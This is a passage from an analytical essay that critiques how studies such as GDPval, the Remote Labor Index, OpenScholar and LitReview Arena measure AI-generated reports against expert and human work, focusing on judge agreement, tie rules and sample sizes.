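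| Setting | Questions | Pairwise comparisons | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 from the benchmark, assigned at random | 600, with two annotators each | Overall preference |
| Near-expert | 20 from the benchmark, within or near the annotator's specialty | 60 | Criteria, then overall preference |
| Deep-expert | 25 that the annotators wrote on topics they knew intimately | 75 | Criteria, then overall preference |

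The annotators flagged irrelevant passages as they read and rated from 1 to 5 how fully each report covered what they had expected. They also chose five to eight central claims and checked them against the evidence from the cited sources. A set of three reports took 90 minutes to evaluate this way. Each annotator handled five questions per setting, except that the mathematician took part only in the deep-expert setting.

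The next table gives the share of comparisons in which the automatic judge's score on each criterion agreed with the annotator's overall preference, and with the annotator's judgement of that same criterion:

| Automatic score | Near-expert, overall preference | Near-expert, same criterion | Deep-expert, overall preference | Deep-expert, same criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
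| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

Agreement with the annotators rose most for answer recall when the automatic scores were compared with ratings on each criterion instead of overall preference. The recall score agreed with the annotators' ratings of coverage in about 60% of comparisons, though it looks useless when judged by overall preference. Agreement also rose for relevance and citation recall, but hardly changed for citation precision.

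One reason may be that the annotators and the automatic judge had checked different claims. In a follow-up, 15 researchers therefore assessed 80 claims that the judge had also assessed. They agreed with it 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on whether a particular citation supported it. When they disagreed about full support, the judge was more lenient in 85% of cases. These percentages aren't comparable with those in the table, because they come from yes-or-no decisions about single claims, not comparisons of whole reports.

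The average score agreed with overall preference more often in the near-expert setting (65.0%) than in the random one (51.6%). Greater expertise may explain the difference, but the annotators had also just spent much of the 90 minutes on the four criteria that make up the automatic score, which could have influenced their choice of winner.

### Near-experts and deep-experts

The automatic judge's overall score agreed with near-experts' preferences in 65.0% of comparisons (tau 0.50) and with deep-experts' preferences in 57.3% (tau 0.25). Hwang and colleagues conclude that a language model can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report, but can't yet reproduce the judgement of someone who knows the topic intimately.

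This is plausible, but the samples are too small to establish it. The two percentages are 39 of 60 comparisons and 43 of 75, and the difference of about 8 points has a margin of error of at least 16 points either way. The difference was also inconsistent across criteria, as deep-experts agreed with the judge more than near-experts did about relevance but less about citation recall.

Other things changed besides expertise. The deep-experts wrote their own questions, which may have been harder than those in the benchmark, and the mathematician joined the group. The researchers also lost access to Elicit and replaced it with Falcon. Elicit had caused much of the earlier disagreement, so replacing it should have raised agreement, which makes the drop in agreement a little more convincing.

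In another follow-up, the annotators reconsidered 151 passages where they and the automatic judge had disagreed about relevance. They saw the judge's reasoning when it was available, and could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Near-experts and deep-experts both kept their own answer 15% to 17% of the time, but near-experts switched more often, while deep-experts more often called the difference subjective. The researchers report that this contrast is significant (p = 0.004), but their test treats the 151 passages as independent when they came from only 20 questions and five people.

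### Is the disagreement taste or noise?

Hwang and colleagues argue that experts disagree largely because they have different ideas of a good report. To support this, they compared each annotator's overall preferences with their ratings of the reports on each criterion. The annotator with the pseudonym FancyFox tended to prefer reports that scored well on relevance and recall. WoolyCat's preferences followed citation recall and relevance more closely. Organisation, flow and background information also mattered more to some annotators than to others.

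These patterns could also arise by chance. Four of the annotators contributed 30 comparisons each in the two smaller settings, and the mathematician contributed 15. A rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points with 30 comparisons and 25 points with 15, and the true margins are wider because the three results from each question are not independent. With five people and four criteria, some sizeable differences between annotators would be likely even if everyone had the same priorities.

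The annotators also judged reports on different questions. If the reports FancyFox ranked happened to differ mainly in coverage, coverage would have decided most of FancyFox's rankings, regardless of what FancyFox generally prefers. Two people ranked the same reports only in the random setting, and they didn't judge the reports on the criteria there.

Wang and colleagues did more to account for chance in their study of medical summaries. Four of their five raters made 100 pairwise comparisons each, and the fifth made 50. They ranked the systems separately for each rater and then combined the rankings. To estimate the error in this combined ranking, they repeatedly drew random samples from each rater's verdicts and recalculated it. The same resampling could show whether FancyFox and WoolyCat differ by more than chance would produce.

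Asking people to judge the same documents again is a more direct test. A person's taste should stay the same from one week to the next, so careless errors should show up as changed verdicts. In *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), researchers who compared AI answers to scientific questions gave the same verdict 94% of the time when they judged the same pairs again at least two weeks later. A second expert from a closely related field agreed with the first only 82% of the time.

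Two people with the same opinions who each wavered only this much would also agree about 94% of the time. On this estimate, 12 of the 18 percentage points of disagreement come from lasting differences between people. Annotators were most consistent with themselves (96%) and agreed least with each other (78%) on reports in the humanities and social sciences, as one would expect if taste mattered most there.

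This supports the view that much expert disagreement isn't random, but lasting differences don't always come from taste. Someone who doesn't know a key paper won't notice that it's missing either time. On SciArena, users submit their own questions, so the first judge probably also understood the question's purpose better than the second did. Some people may also have remembered their first verdict.

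The report annotators had more to read, so they probably made more random errors. Their reconsidered verdicts on relevance suggest that both mistakes and differences in taste caused disagreement. Sometimes they switched to the judge's answer, which suggests a mistake, and sometimes they called the difference subjective, which suggests taste but is also an easy way to avoid admitting a mistake. We can't tell from the study how much of the 45% disagreement came from each.

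### Why published agreement figures are not comparable

Hwang and colleagues collected figures from other studies that test automatic judges against expert preferences. These include *OpenScholar* (2024), whose experts compared AI answers with human-written ones, *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), *DeepResearchGym* (2025) and *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The table corrects a few entries from the original papers:

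| Study | Systems | Agreement between experts | Agreement of automatic judge with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| *OpenScholar* | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| Yifei and colleagues | 2 | 84% | 74% |
| *DeepResearchGym* | 7 | kappa 0.87 | kappa 0.72 to 0.89, by criterion |

Reported agreement between experts ranges from 55% to 84%, but the percentages measure different things. Hwang and colleagues' result rises from 55.0% to 82.9% when they change the rule for ties.

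Yifei and colleagues let experts declare a tie or call both answers bad. They tested automatic judges against the most common expert verdict, apparently only where it named a winner, and present the 84% as the upper limit for those judges. If the 84% also excludes cases without a winner, it leaves out many comparisons of the kind that lowered agreement among the report annotators.

*DeepResearch Bench* had three experts score each report and derived their preferences from the scores. The automatic judge's 71.3% is its agreement with the experts' average scores. Its small lead over the 68.4% agreement between experts doesn't mean that it is better than an expert, because an average of three people's scores is steadier than one person's and therefore easier to match. On 13 of the 50 tasks, the experts' scores were so inconsistent that the researchers left those tasks out of some of their analyses.

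*DeepResearchGym* has the highest agreement of the five. Its kappa of 0.87 means the judges agreed about 94% of the time, if both reports were equally likely to win. But the judges had to choose a winner, and all seven judges had co-written the paper, so they may have shared an idea of what a good report looks like. Many of the choices were probably also easy, because two of the seven systems were built to give short answers and served as a lower limit.

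A reader therefore can't conclude that the experts behind the 84% were more careful than those behind the 55%. A fair comparison would need the same tie rule and systems equally far apart in quality.

### What the researchers recommend

Hwang and colleagues recommend using overall preference only to test how well an automatic judge ranks systems. To test the judge's score on a single criterion, experts should assess that criterion under the same instructions as the judge. The results for answer recall support this well, since the score looked useless under one test and reasonable under the other.

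They also ask researchers to report who the annotators were, which systems they compared and where they disagreed. Publishing the tie rule and the number of ties would also help, because nobody can check a figure like the 82.9% without them.

Last, they recommend matching the experts to the purpose. If a criterion needs detailed knowledge of a topic, specialists should write the questions themselves, with guidance to keep them substantive. If the automatic judge should imitate a general user, near-experts may be the better standard. The advice is sensible, but it rests mainly on comparing 20 questions with 25. A stronger test would have near-experts and deep-experts rank the same reports on the same questions.

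## Professionals compare AI work with the work of a colleague

The experts in the last two studies compared AI systems only with one another. *GDPval*, OpenAI's study of 220 work tasks, includes an experienced professional's work for every task, so its results show how often an AI system matches that work.

### What the experts saw

Each task is a request, usually with reference files, for a deliverable such as a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. In an example on a conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii needs a formatted guide to handling reservations. One reference file lists the steps and another contains screenshots. The experts who judged a task like this saw the request, the reference files and two or more finished guides, and ranked the guides. The researchers removed the names of AI systems from the file names but left style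 and content unchanged, so experts could still identify the source from the style.

Professionals judged work from their own occupation, so lawyers judged legal work and nurses judged nursing work. Patwardhan and colleagues accepted fewer than one in ten applicants as task writers, and recruited additional people from each occupation as judges.

Each system produced three deliverables per task, and three experts judged each deliverable. That gives nine verdicts per task, or 1,980 per system over the 220 tasks, but the nine verdicts on a task are no more independent than the three votes per topic in the survey study.

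The human baseline has an advantage because the professional who supplied the deliverable also wrote the request, based the task on real work, and knew exactly what the request was meant to produce. An AI system had only the text and the files. The researchers limited this advantage by having a second member of the occupation confirm that a colleague could do the task with the material provided. The judges later rated 89% of the requests as well specified.

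Such complete instructions also help the AI systems. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data. The win rates therefore apply to work that somebody has already described in full, and describing it is often a large part of the job.

Only one professional did each task. If two had done it, the researchers could have measured how often experts prefer one professional's work to the other's and how often they call it a tie, and compared the AI systems' results with those rates.

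### Wins, ties and the level of parity

The main measure in *GDPval* is the share of comparisons in which experts rated the AI deliverable as good as or better than the human one. In October 2025 the highest score was 47.6%, for Claude Opus 4.1. Newer systems have since scored higher.

OpenAI, in *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), published three versions of the score for each of three systems, which makes it possible to work out the ties and losses:

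| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Ties (by subtraction) | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Losses (by subtraction) | 61.2% | 29.1% | 25.9% |
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Ties as half a win (calculated) | 37.2% | 60.4% | 67.1% |
| "No ties" | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

OpenAI doesn't explain the "no ties" score, but it is within a percentage point of what each system would get if a tie counted as half a win.

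The measured gap between models depends heavily on whether ties are counted. GPT-5.2 Pro leads GPT-5.2 Thinking by three points on wins or ties but by ten on clear wins. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, wins or ties rose by 32 points, and more than half of that rise came from ties, which went from 3% to 21%. Some increase in ties is natural as AI work gets closer to the professional's, but this one is large, and a change in the instructions or the judges between the two rounds could also have contributed.

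Ties also change the score that represents equal quality, or parity. If a share t of comparisons between two equally good sources end in ties, each source will score (1 + t)/2 on wins plus ties and (1 − t)/2 on wins alone. With 21.1% ties, parity is about 61% for wins plus ties and 39% for wins alone. On their poster, Patwardhan and colleagues put the parity line for wins plus ties at 50%, which is too low unless ties are rare. GPT-5.2 Thinking also exceeds the stricter 61% line, since experts preferred its work in 49.8% of comparisons and the professional's in 29.1%.

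Readers can easily confuse the two measures because both are in use. The research group Epoch AI takes its figures from the public *GDPval* leaderboard and shows wins alone by default, with wins plus ties as an option. The same system can therefore appear with 50% in a chart of wins alone and 71% in a chart of wins plus ties.

### Which results came from people

OpenAI credited the 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking to expert human judges. The scores it published in 2026 are higher, but it didn't state who or what had judged the work:

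| Date | System | Wins or ties | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Experts |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | Experts |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | Not stated |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | Not stated |

The March figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, which compares it directly with the 70.9% for GPT‑5.2. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that both figures came from the same kind of judging. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) also reported 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If an automatic judge produced these scores, GPT‑5.5's lead of less than five points over Claude could partly reflect the judge's preference for OpenAI's style.

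By July 2026, OpenAI's results table no longer included the win rate against professionals. *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead lists Elo scores on a variant called GDPval-AA v2. Elo scores are Bradley–Terry strengths on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points usually means odds of ten to one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and Claude Fable 5 scored 1,760, so Claude would win about 52% of their comparisons. The table includes only AI systems, so these scores don't show how often either one would beat a professional. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that the materials for that later launch contained no *GDPval* result.

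The most recent scores known to come from human experts are therefore those for GPT-5.2, which are almost a year old.

### How often the experts agreed

With half credit for ties, pairs of experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and the automatic judge agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report kappa, arguing that it is less suited to an ordered scale of loss, tie and win. This isn't a strong reason, since weighted versions of kappa also give partial credit for near misses.

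Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 70.8% is about 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A kappa that also accounted for the experts' general preference for the human work would be below 0.42. As in the last two studies, experts agreed most when the documents differed most, which in this study was in comparisons involving the weakest AI systems.

The two figures are five points apart and are comparable in that both measure how well something predicts a single expert's verdict. By that standard, the automatic judge does almost as well as a second expert.

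However, the 65.7% is less impressive than it looks because one side won most of the comparisons, which also explains the automatic judge's high agreement on ScholarQA and Perplexity. The human deliverable won about 87% of comparisons against GPT-4o, 71% against o4-mini, 65% against o3, 61% against GPT-5 and 52% against Claude Opus 4.1. A judge that always chose the human's work would therefore have matched an expert about 67% of the time, averaged over these five systems. This comparison is rough because the published average also covers Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

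A judge that always chose the human's work could not rank AI systems, because it would give them all a win rate of zero. It would therefore help to know how closely the automatic judge's win rate for each system matched the experts', and how often the automatic judge agreed with the experts when they preferred the AI work.

The automatic judge may also make different kinds of mistakes from the experts. It runs on GPT-5, and its judgements agreed less with the experts' on work by OpenAI's more capable models. The researchers connect this to earlier evidence that language models favour their own output. A preference for one company's documents would bias the results however many tasks were judged, whereas experts' random errors largely cancel out over many tasks.

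The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the automatic judge couldn't assess them reliably. It has no internet access, so it can't assess a task that involves finding music online. It can run only Python code, which ruled out three software tasks. Missing fonts can make a document look different from what a person would see, and the judge has trouble with sounds other than speech. The 65.7% covers only the remaining tasks and runs without technical errors. The researchers still recommend human experts and describe the automatic judge as experimental.

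### How bad were the losses?

A loss in *GDPval* can mean that the AI deliverable was slightly less detailed than the professional's or that it would have harmed a patient. To tell these apart, Patwardhan and colleagues took deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts from the same occupation to rate how serious the failure was. The last column below applies their ratings to all of GPT-5's work, assuming that the rated deliverables were typical of the 61% that lost:

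| Second expert's rating | Share of losses | Approximate share of all work |
|---|---|---|
| The AI work was better | 23% | 14% |
| Acceptable, but weaker than the human work | about 48% | 29% |
| Bad and unfit for use | about 26% | 16% |
| Catastrophic | about 3% | 2% |

"Catastrophic" meant harmful or dangerously wrong, such as giving a wrong diagnosis, insulting a customer or recommending fraud. On this estimate, about 18% of GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use, far fewer than the 61% that lost the comparison, and about 2% could have done serious harm.

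A win rate gives these failures the same weight. Suppose system X loses 40% of its comparisons, and each loss means $50 of extra work. System Y loses 30%, but one in ten of its losses causes $10,000 of damage, and the rest cost $50 each. X's failures cost an average of $20 per task and Y's cost about $314, although Y has the better win rate.

The researchers rechecked only GPT-5's losses, and 23% of the new ratings reversed the first verdict. That is roughly the share one would expect from experts who agree about 71% of the time. It doesn't show that GPT-5's true win rate was 14 points higher, because a second look at its wins would probably have reversed some of those too.

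The second round also appears not to have been blind. Raters could answer that they disagreed with the original expert and thought the AI work was better, so they knew which deliverable came from the AI system and that it had lost. This could have made them more reluctant to reverse the verdict. No one rated the severity of mistakes in the human deliverables, or in the AI deliverables that won. If the first expert missed a dangerous error in an attractive AI report, that report could have won its comparison, and the error would not be counted in the 3%.

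### What the written reasons revealed

The researchers sorted the experts' written reasons for four systems' losses, giving each deliverable one label, or none if the reason was unclear.

| System | Main findings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Lost mostly through poor formatting and had the fewest failures to follow instructions |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Lost most often by not following instructions, but did especially well on appearance |
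| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Lost most often by not following instructions, and often promised files that it didn't deliver or ignored reference data |
| Grok 4 | Had the same main problems as Gemini, but few errors of accuracy |

All four sometimes invented data or miscalculated. The win rates by file type support the contrast between GPT-5 and Claude. GPT-5 did best on plain text, and Claude did best on every other type, including PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. But different occupations use different file types, so these win rates don't independently prove that Claude's advantage was visual.

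The reasons were specific enough to act on. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The researchers wrote new instructions for GPT-5 to turn each page into an image and inspect it, avoid unusual characters and check its work. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%. GPT-5's win rate against the professionals rose by five percentage points.

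The improvement also shows that the win rate partly measures presentation, because the change added nothing to GPT-5's knowledge of law or nursing. Some of the gain, however, may have come from checking the content more carefully.

Each deliverable gets only one label, so if a report ignored half the request and also contained a wrong total, experts could record only one of these problems. A system that often fails to deliver the right file may therefore seem to make few accuracy errors, because experts had already rejected its work for the more obvious reason. This may partly explain Grok's good result on accuracy.

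### Judging took about a quarter as long as doing the work

An expert judging a task for the first time needed 109 minutes on average, while a professional took 404 minutes to do the task. At the median wage for each occupation, the judging cost $86 and the work $361.

These figures are rough. The researchers measured the judging time with software, but the professionals estimated their own working time, and others in their occupation checked the estimates. Another table in the paper gives averages of about 9.5 hours and $398 for the same 220 tasks, instead of 6.7 hours and $361, and the researchers don't explain the difference. The wage figures are probably too low, because the experts had far more experience than a typical worker in their occupation.

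Having each expert judge several deliverables per task saves time, because the 109 minutes include reading the request and the reference files, which the expert needn't study as closely after the first deliverable. But it also gives each expert's taste more influence on the result.

Checking AI work in an office takes time for the same reason. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times as fast as the professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated the time needed if a professional reviews GPT-5's attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt isn't good enough. GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes, the review takes 109, and the professional has to redo 61% of the tasks:

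4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This is only 1.12 times as fast as doing all the work by hand. The estimate assumes that every deliverable that lost has to be redone, though the second round of ratings suggests that many of them were usable.

### The Remote Labor Index uses the human work as a yardstick

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, also compared AI work with a professional's, but they didn't hide which was which. They bought 240 completed projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as video, architecture, product design and game development. For each project, trained evaluators read the brief and examined the freelancer's work, which the form called the reference. They then chose one of three verdicts on the AI system's work:

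1. It doesn't fulfil the brief as well as the reference, or is much worse, and a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It fulfils the brief as well as the reference, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for verdict 2 and is also better than the reference overall.

Three evaluators judged each project and the majority decided. The automation rate is the share of projects with verdict 2 or 3. Like wins plus ties in *GDPval*, it counts work that is at least as good as a professional's. Evaluators were told which work was human, which makes sense if the purpose was to show them what the client accepted. They were not to penalise the AI system for a minor omission that the freelancer had also made. But their training also covered typical AI failures, such as unreadable text in images, and evaluators who know the work is AI-made may look harder for these failures.

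GPT-5 scored 38.8% on wins or ties in *GDPval* but only 1.7% on the *Remote Labor Index*. Bias from the lack of blinding can't account for much of this gap, because many of the failures were obvious. Mazeika and colleagues describe videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Of the AI deliverables, 17.6% had corrupted files, 35.7% were incomplete, 45.6% were of poor quality and 14.8% had inconsistencies between files. These percentages add up to more than 100 because the *Remote Labor Index*, unlike *GDPval*, allowed several labels for the same deliverable.

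The choice of projects explains much of the gap. The freelancers had spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project, and the researchers excluded content writing because AI systems could already do much of it. In *GDPval*, too, AI systems won less often on longer tasks.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, far more often than the experts in *GDPval*. But they accepted only 2.5% of the best AI system's projects, so nearly every verdict was a rejection. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the work at random would also agree 94% of the time. The agreement rate shows that the evaluators recognised bad work, but it is almost no evidence that they agreed on which few deliverables deserved to pass.

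Evaluators also compared AI deliverables with each other, in random order and labelled only by number. They gave the same verdict in 56.9% of these comparisons and picked opposite winners in 5.9%. In the remaining 37.2%, one evaluator declared a tie and the other chose a winner. If those cases count as half an agreement, the agreement rate is 75.5%, close to the 70.8% in *GDPval* under the same rule. Most of the apparent difference in reliability between the two studies therefore comes from how many hopeless deliverables each included and how each counted ties.

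Evaluators could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw, so obvious failures also made the judging quick. They took 11.4 minutes on average to compare AI work with a freelancer's, whereas comparisons in *GDPval* took 109 minutes. Comparing two AI deliverables took 17.4 minutes.

The researchers rechecked every deliverable that had passed. They rechecked only 50 randomly chosen projects for good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected, and found none. With a sample of 50, up to 5.8% of rejections could still be wrong, so the best score in 2025 could have been about 8% instead of 2.5%. That error rate wouldn't matter much for a system that passes half the projects.

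Scores have risen a great deal since then. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mazeika and colleagues had predicted that evaluators would need more time and agree less often as AI work improved. Two evaluators who each passed 41.3% of the work at random would agree only 52% of the time, so the 94.4% agreement from 2025 isn't evidence that the newer scores are reliable.

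## Researchers compare AI and human literature reviews

Two studies of AI-written literature reviews also compare them with human writing, and their main results conflict. In *OpenScholar*, experts preferred answers from two versions of an AI system to answers by other researchers 51% and 70% of the time. In *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AI systems won only 23.0% of decisive comparisons with human drafts. Most of the difference is probably due to the human texts, which seem to have been much harder to beat in *LitReview Arena*.

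### An hour's work against OpenScholar

OpenScholar searches 45 million open-access papers and writes answers to scientific questions, with citations. The preprint appeared in 2024, and Ai2 announced in February 2026 that *Nature* had accepted the paper (*Now in Nature*, 2026). The evaluation covered two versions of OpenScholar, as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on its own, without a search tool. OpenScholar-GPT4o uses GPT-4o to write the answers, and OpenScholar-8B uses a much smaller model trained for the purpose.

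The human baseline came from 12 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers with at least three years of research experience. They wrote and answered 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine. The OpenScholar team wanted questions that the writers were curious about, not ones they could already answer. Writers could use search engines but not language models. They timed themselves, and took 57 minutes per answer on average.

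Sixteen experts, including the 12 writers, judged the answers, but nobody judged answers to their own questions. The experts rated each answer from 1 to 5 for organisation, coverage, relevance and usefulness. They also chose the better of the two answers or declared a tie. One to three experts judged each comparison.

| System | Wins against human | Ties | Losses | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
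| GPT-4o alone | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 37% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 58% |
| OpenScholar-GPT4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 75% |

The published 51% counts ties against OpenScholar-8B, so it understates how well the system did. Its lead is still uncertain. Counting each of the 108 questions once would give it about 55 wins and 40 losses, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. OpenScholar-GPT4o's lead is too large to be due to chance.

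The 68% agreement between the experts rises only to 70% under a more relaxed rule for ties.

### Did the experts just prefer longer answers?

Experts could explain their choices if they wished. The OpenScholar team read 59 of these comments and found that experts gave coverage as a key reason in 29%, relevance in 23%, organisation in 12% and citations in 9%. In at least a quarter of the comments, they gave some other reason. The ratings also suggest that coverage mattered. OpenScholar-8B scored 0.7 points higher than the human answers for coverage, but lower for organisation and relevance.

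A longer answer has more room for coverage, and the systems' win rates rose with their length:

| Source | Mean length in words | Papers cited | Wins against human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 290 | 6.0 | – |
| GPT-4o alone | 281 | 3.8 | 31.9% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 579 | 21.6 | 50.8% |
| OpenScholar-GPT4o | 716 | 9.8 | 70.0% |

Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* gives different average lengths from the *Nature* version: 424 words for the human answers, and 706 and 1,447 for the two OpenScholar versions. The difference may come from how the words were counted. In both sets of figures, OpenScholar's answers were far longer than the human ones.

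To test whether length explained the result, the OpenScholar team had GPT-4o summarise OpenScholar-GPT4o's answers to 50 randomly chosen questions. The summaries averaged 333 words. Experts preferred them to the human answers, or declared a tie, 75% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the full answers, so halving the length made almost no difference.

This is good evidence that length isn't the whole explanation, but it may still have had a moderate effect. With 50 questions, the 95% interval is about 62% to 85%. The 75% also combines wins and ties, so some wins may have become ties. Summarising also changed more than the length. Experts scored the summaries 4.6 for coverage, compared with 4.38 for the full answers, although a summary can't cover more than the text it summarises. Either the rewriting made the answers look better or this group of experts and questions produced higher scores.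 A stronger test would also have given the human writers time to expand their answers to 700 words.

### Ratings moved with the competitor, and citations counted for little

The usefulness ratings show how much the experts' standards depended on what they were comparing. The paper reports how often experts rated each system's answers useful (4 or 5 out of 5) and how far this was above or below the human figure. Subtracting gives the rating of the human answers in each pairing:

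| Human answers compared with | Human answers rated useful |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 84% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 63% |
| OpenScholar-GPT4o | 58% |

All three systems answered the same 108 questions, so experts rated the same human answers in each comparison. They found the human answers useful beside a short AI answer and much less useful beside a long, detailed one. Different experts may have judged the different pairings, which could account for some of the drop. But many experts would probably have been satisfied with a human answer that lost to OpenScholar-GPT4o if they had seen it alone.

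The experts also had little time to check facts, as they spent an average of five minutes on each comparison. A human answer and one from OpenScholar-GPT4o total about 1,000 words. Reading both at 250 words a minute would take four minutes, leaving one minute to give eight ratings and choose between the answers.

The experts seem to have rarely checked citations, judging by their ratings of GPT-4o. An automatic check found that less than 1% of GPT-4o's citations supported the text, compared with 44% for the human answers and 38% for OpenScholar-GPT4o. Yet experts rated 70% of GPT-4o's answers useful and preferred almost a third of them to the human ones. The OpenScholar team acknowledges that experts may have paid more attention to the overall writing quality than to facts and citations.

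### Matching experts to topics in LitReview Arena

Zhao and colleagues used a language model to reduce highly cited surveys of AI research, published between 2022 and 2025, to one topic each. They gave every AI system the same short request to conduct a literature review on each topic. Four of the nine systems, including GPT-5.2 and Sonar Deep Research, search the web or work in several steps. The other five are plain language models.

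All 105 judges had written AI papers. Each completed a questionnaire about their research areas, their publications and at least five papers they knew well, and the researchers used the answers to assign topics. The questionnaire listed 50 subfields in eight areas, including language processing and robotics.

This matching is more careful than in most studies, but it may still have been loose. Zhao and colleagues report how many of the 107 questionnaire respondents ticked at least one subfield in each of the eight areas. The counts add up to 552, so the average respondent claimed some familiarity with about five areas. Many judges probably had some expertise in the topic they judged but not deep expertise. The study didn't include unmatched judges for comparison, so it can't show how much the matching improved the verdicts.

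The judges saw two drafts side by side in random order, without names, and could look up sources. They gave a separate verdict on each of five questions, with written reasons. The last column shows how far GPT-5.2, the best of the nine AI systems overall, was behind the human drafts in Elo points:

| Criterion | Which draft… | GPT-5.2's deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | cites a more complete set of relevant papers? | 155 |
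| Claim support | backs its main claims better with citations? | 29 |
| Paper structure | organises earlier work more helpfully? | 180 |
| Research suggestions | identifies more important and less obvious gaps? | 249 |
| Overall utility | would you prefer as a starting point? | 220 |

For each question, judges could choose either draft, a tie or "Both Bad". The instructions warned them not to reward fluent writing, a large number of citations or vague remarks about future work.

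The final version of *LitReview Arena* reports about 3,000 judgements. An earlier draft reports the same win rate, but gives the number of judgements as 4,984 in its abstract and about 3,000 in its main text.

### What the 23.0% covers

Human drafts won 696 of the 904 comparisons in which the judge picked an overall winner, and AI drafts won 208. The win rate leaves out ties and "Both Bad" verdicts, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

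In the abstract, the 23.0% is the rate for the strongest systems, but in the results section it is the rate for AI systems in general. The results section is more likely to be right, because the 904 comparisons are nearly a third of all the judgements, which is too many for only one or two of the nine systems. If the figure combines all nine, the best system must have won more than 23% of its comparisons.

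The Elo ratings don't settle the question. GPT-5.2 is rated 220 points below the human drafts, which on the usual scale implies that it would win 22% of its comparisons with them, close to the abstract's 23%. But the ratings of all nine systems imply an average win rate of only about 5%. Reporting each system's win rate against the human drafts would have resolved this.

Systems built for literature reviews came closer to the human drafts. On a subset of topics, Open Deep Research was 80 points behind the human drafts overall, while the general systems with search or several steps averaged 401 points behind. OpenScholar is also a specialised system, so the choice of AI systems may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

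### Agreement was high on the overall verdict only

Two experts agreed far more often about which draft was better overall than about most of the separate criteria:

| Criterion | Two experts | Automatic judge and expert | Two automatic judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 83.3% | 58.6% | 78.3% |
| Claim support | 55.6% | 55.4% | 74.7% |
| Paper structure | 63.9% | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| Research suggestions | 55.6% | 62.0% | 73.9% |
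| Overall utility | 86.1% | 60.6% | 74.7% |

All the figures for two experts match multiples of 1/36 to the published precision, so they probably come from only 36 pairs of verdicts. With 36 pairs, the 95% interval for the 86.1% figure is 71% to 94%.

Zhao and colleagues write that experts agreed with one another more consistently than automatic judges did on structure and research suggestions, but their figures show the reverse. On research suggestions, an expert agreed slightly more often with the automatic judge than with another expert. Although the difference is too small to matter, it doesn't support the idea that experts share a clear standard for a good research suggestion.

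The columns also use different scoring rules. When an expert chose a tie or "Both Bad", the automatic judge received half credit whatever it answered, so it could not reach 100%. This makes its 60.6% on overall utility look somewhat worse beside the experts' 86.1%.

The researchers conclude that structure and research suggestions predict overall preference best, because system rankings on these criteria correlate with the overall ranking at 0.99 and 0.96, compared with 0.90 for coverage. They leave out claim support, which also correlates at 0.96 in the published ratings. With only ten competitors, a few swapped places in the rankings account for all these differences.

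Individual comparisons don't always follow the system-level pattern. In the two cases that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail, the draft with the better structure lost overall. One expert, comparing reviews of how to validate medical image analysis, preferred the second draft's organisation but chose the first draft because it covered more and connected the choice of measure to clinical risks. This is similar to the most common reason for experts' preferences in *OpenScholar*.

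### The automatic judge got the human drafts wrong

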